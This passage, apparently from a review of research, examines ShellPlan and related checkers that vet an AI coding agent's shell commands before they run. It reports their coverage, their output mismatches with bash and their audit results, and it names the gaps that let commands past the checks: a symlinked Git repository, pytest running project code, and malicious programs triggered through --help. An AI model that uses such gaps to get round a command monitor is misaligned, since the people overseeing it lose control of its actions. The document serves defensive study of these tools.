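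Four of the ten harmless tasks deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan does not support, and these four account for 15 of the 19 additional failures. On the six ordinary development tasks, completion across all models fell from 53 of 60 to 49, a difference that could be due to chance. A user could also approve some of the escalated commands, which would allow more tasks to be completed but require more of the user's attention.

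### Coverage of real commands

The loss on ordinary work depends heavily on how agents write their commands. To measure this, Li fixed the method in advance, then applied ShellPlan to the shell commands in NL2Bash and to recorded sessions of agents repairing real software projects. Forty-eight of the sessions used SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and twelve used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent.

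| Source | Commands counted | Admitted by ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified sessions | read-only steps | 343 of 456 (75.2%) |
| OpenHands sessions | read-only steps | 0 of 108 (0.0%) |
| NL2Bash | all distinct commands | 434 of 1,523 (28.5%) |

The OpenHands result occurred because every command in those sessions began by changing to the project directory with `cd`, which ShellPlan does not support. Across both sets of sessions, `cd` and the line-numbering program `nl` caused 198 of the 221 escalations of read-only steps. Adding `nl` would mainly require another specification. Supporting `cd` would require ShellPlan to track the current directory throughout a plan, which is more work but does not seem to conflict with the design.

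The NL2Bash figure is harder to interpret. The collection includes commands that change files, and a read-only policy should refuse those.

Read-only steps are also only part of what a coding agent does. ShellPlan admitted 348 of the 1,457 shell commands in the 60 sessions, or about 24%, under the read-only policy. Many of the others edited files or ran programs. In a separate test, ShellPlan allowed only 2 to 4 of 20 ordinary changes to project files, even with a policy that permits writing in the workspace.

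A user can permit more programs, but the second theorem does not cover programs without specifications. When the policy also permitted `pytest`, a program that runs a project's tests, 44 of 398 admitted commands had effects that a read-only policy would forbid, and all 44 were runs of `pytest`. A test program executes code from the project, so no list of options can limit what it does, and a sandbox is better suited to limiting it.

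### Differences from bash

ShellPlan replaces the shell, so it also has to produce the results the agent expects. An agent that receives wrong output may choose a harmful next step even if the command changed nothing. Li therefore compared ShellPlan's output with bash's.

On the SWE-bench Verified sessions, all 343 comparisons matched exactly. Of the 434 admitted NL2Bash commands, 407 matched exactly. Most of the rest stopped with an explicit refusal, exceeded ShellPlan's limit on output or depended on changing information. One revealed a real error, which a short example can reproduce:

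`echo "hello world" | echo test=$(cat)`

In bash, `cat` reads the text from the pipeline, so the command prints `test=hello world`. ShellPlan gives the inner command no input and prints only `test=`. The command is harmless in both cases, but ShellPlan's output is wrong. A smaller mismatch is that ShellPlan prints only one leading slash when the current directory's inherited name begins with two.

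Another fault affects security. When the policy permitted writing in the workspace, ShellPlan failed to recognise an unusual form of Git repository that used symbolic links, and allowed changes to the repository's configuration. Bash later ran programs from such a repository in 20 of 52 follow-up commands. ShellPlan ran none because its other Git checks blocked them. An agent that also had access to a normal shell would not have that protection.

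Earlier versions had more faults than the one used in the reported tests. Three rounds of auditing found eight distinct security problems in the first version and six in the second. In the last round, none of 21 active attacks succeeded. That is a good sign, but the audits also show that a program can have many faults even when there is a proof about its design.

Li also connected ShellPlan to an unmodified coding agent. ShellPlan escalated all five attacks that had succeeded with the agent's own checker. Its low-privilege worker process ran outside the agent's sandbox, so the test did not show how the two protections work together. The test also exposed a problem that no command checker could catch. Before the model wrote anything, the agent product ran Git on its own and started a program named in the project's configuration.

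No independent group has reproduced these results. The code and full proofs were not public when the preprint appeared, and Li plans to release them after the affected companies have had 90 days to fix their products. Until then, outsiders can judge the argument but not whether the program matches it.

### The labour of describing programs

ShellPlan's usefulness depends on how many programs have specifications, and writing them takes time. In *Caruca*, Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues (2025) report that two experts needed over 200 hours of work to study the documentation of 120 commands and decide which types of argument to distinguish. Two graduate students then spent 80 hours recording the options and arguments of those commands, or about 40 minutes per command. That does not include deciding which options are harmful.

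Writing specifications is most useful for the most common programs. In about 666,000 uses of commands from shell scripts on GitHub, the ten most common commands accounted for almost 86%, and nearly 94% of the uses had at most one option. Agents may use a different mix of commands, but a few dozen specifications could probably cover much of their routine reading and searching.

Caruca automates part of the work with the method proposed for SaSh's effect specifications, in which a language model reads the documentation and test runs reveal the effects. For `rm` alone, it generates almost nine million combinations of options, arguments and file states. Its specifications were correct for 59 of the 60 commands that had handwritten ones. The exception was `git`, because Caruca's test environments contained no repositories.

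The language model described 116 of the 120 commands perfectly. For `sort`, it missed three options, including the one that names a compression program for `sort` to run. Such an omission would cause at most a false alarm in ShellPlan, because it escalates any option missing from its specification.

Lamprou and colleagues designed Caruca for tools that find bugs or speed up scripts. A security checker would need more, because Caruca does not vary environment variables, does not model symbolic links, and normally tries at most four options at once.

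### Extracting options from help texts

Another approach uses only the help texts that programs already provide. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, extracts options from these texts and manual pages to catch an agent's mistakes before a command runs. The checker makes three tests:

- Does the shell's parser accept the syntax?
- Does the program exist on this machine?
- Does each option appear in the list extracted for that program?

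If it finds no options for a program, it lets the options pass. It obtained a list for 91.1% of 482 programs.

The test set contained 9,930 commands. One fifth were valid examples from tldr, a public collection of short command guides. The rest contained deliberate errors of four kinds: missing programs, broken syntax, invalid long options and invalid short options.

| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
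|---|---|---|
| Syntax and program name | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| All three checks | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, but ignoring ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

Every false alarm involved a real option that the extraction had missed. Options with one hyphen and several characters, such as `-rf`, are ambiguous because they may be one option or several combined. Ignoring them reduced false alarms. It didn't lower detection, but only because none of the artificial errors had this form, and an agent's real errors might.

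The 91.6% detection rate for invalid options is also less informative than it looks, because it mostly measures how often the checker had a list of options to compare against. Althoubi created the invalid options by choosing ones absent from the extracted help texts, and the checker applies the same test. The detection rate is close to the share of programs for which the extraction produced a list. The study included only 42 commands from a real language model, all valid, so it cannot show how many of an agent's own mistakes the checker would catch.

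The checker tests whether a command is valid, not whether a policy permits it. For example, it accepts the output option of `sort`, which can overwrite a file, because the option appears in the program's help text. To turn the extracted list into a specification like ShellPlan's, someone still has to decide which options are harmless and how many file names the program may receive.

Althoubi also assumes that nobody is trying to deceive the checker. Reading a program's help text often means running the program with `--help`, and a malicious program in a project could do anything when it starts. A security tool would therefore have to collect help texts only from trusted programs, or run the others in a sandbox.
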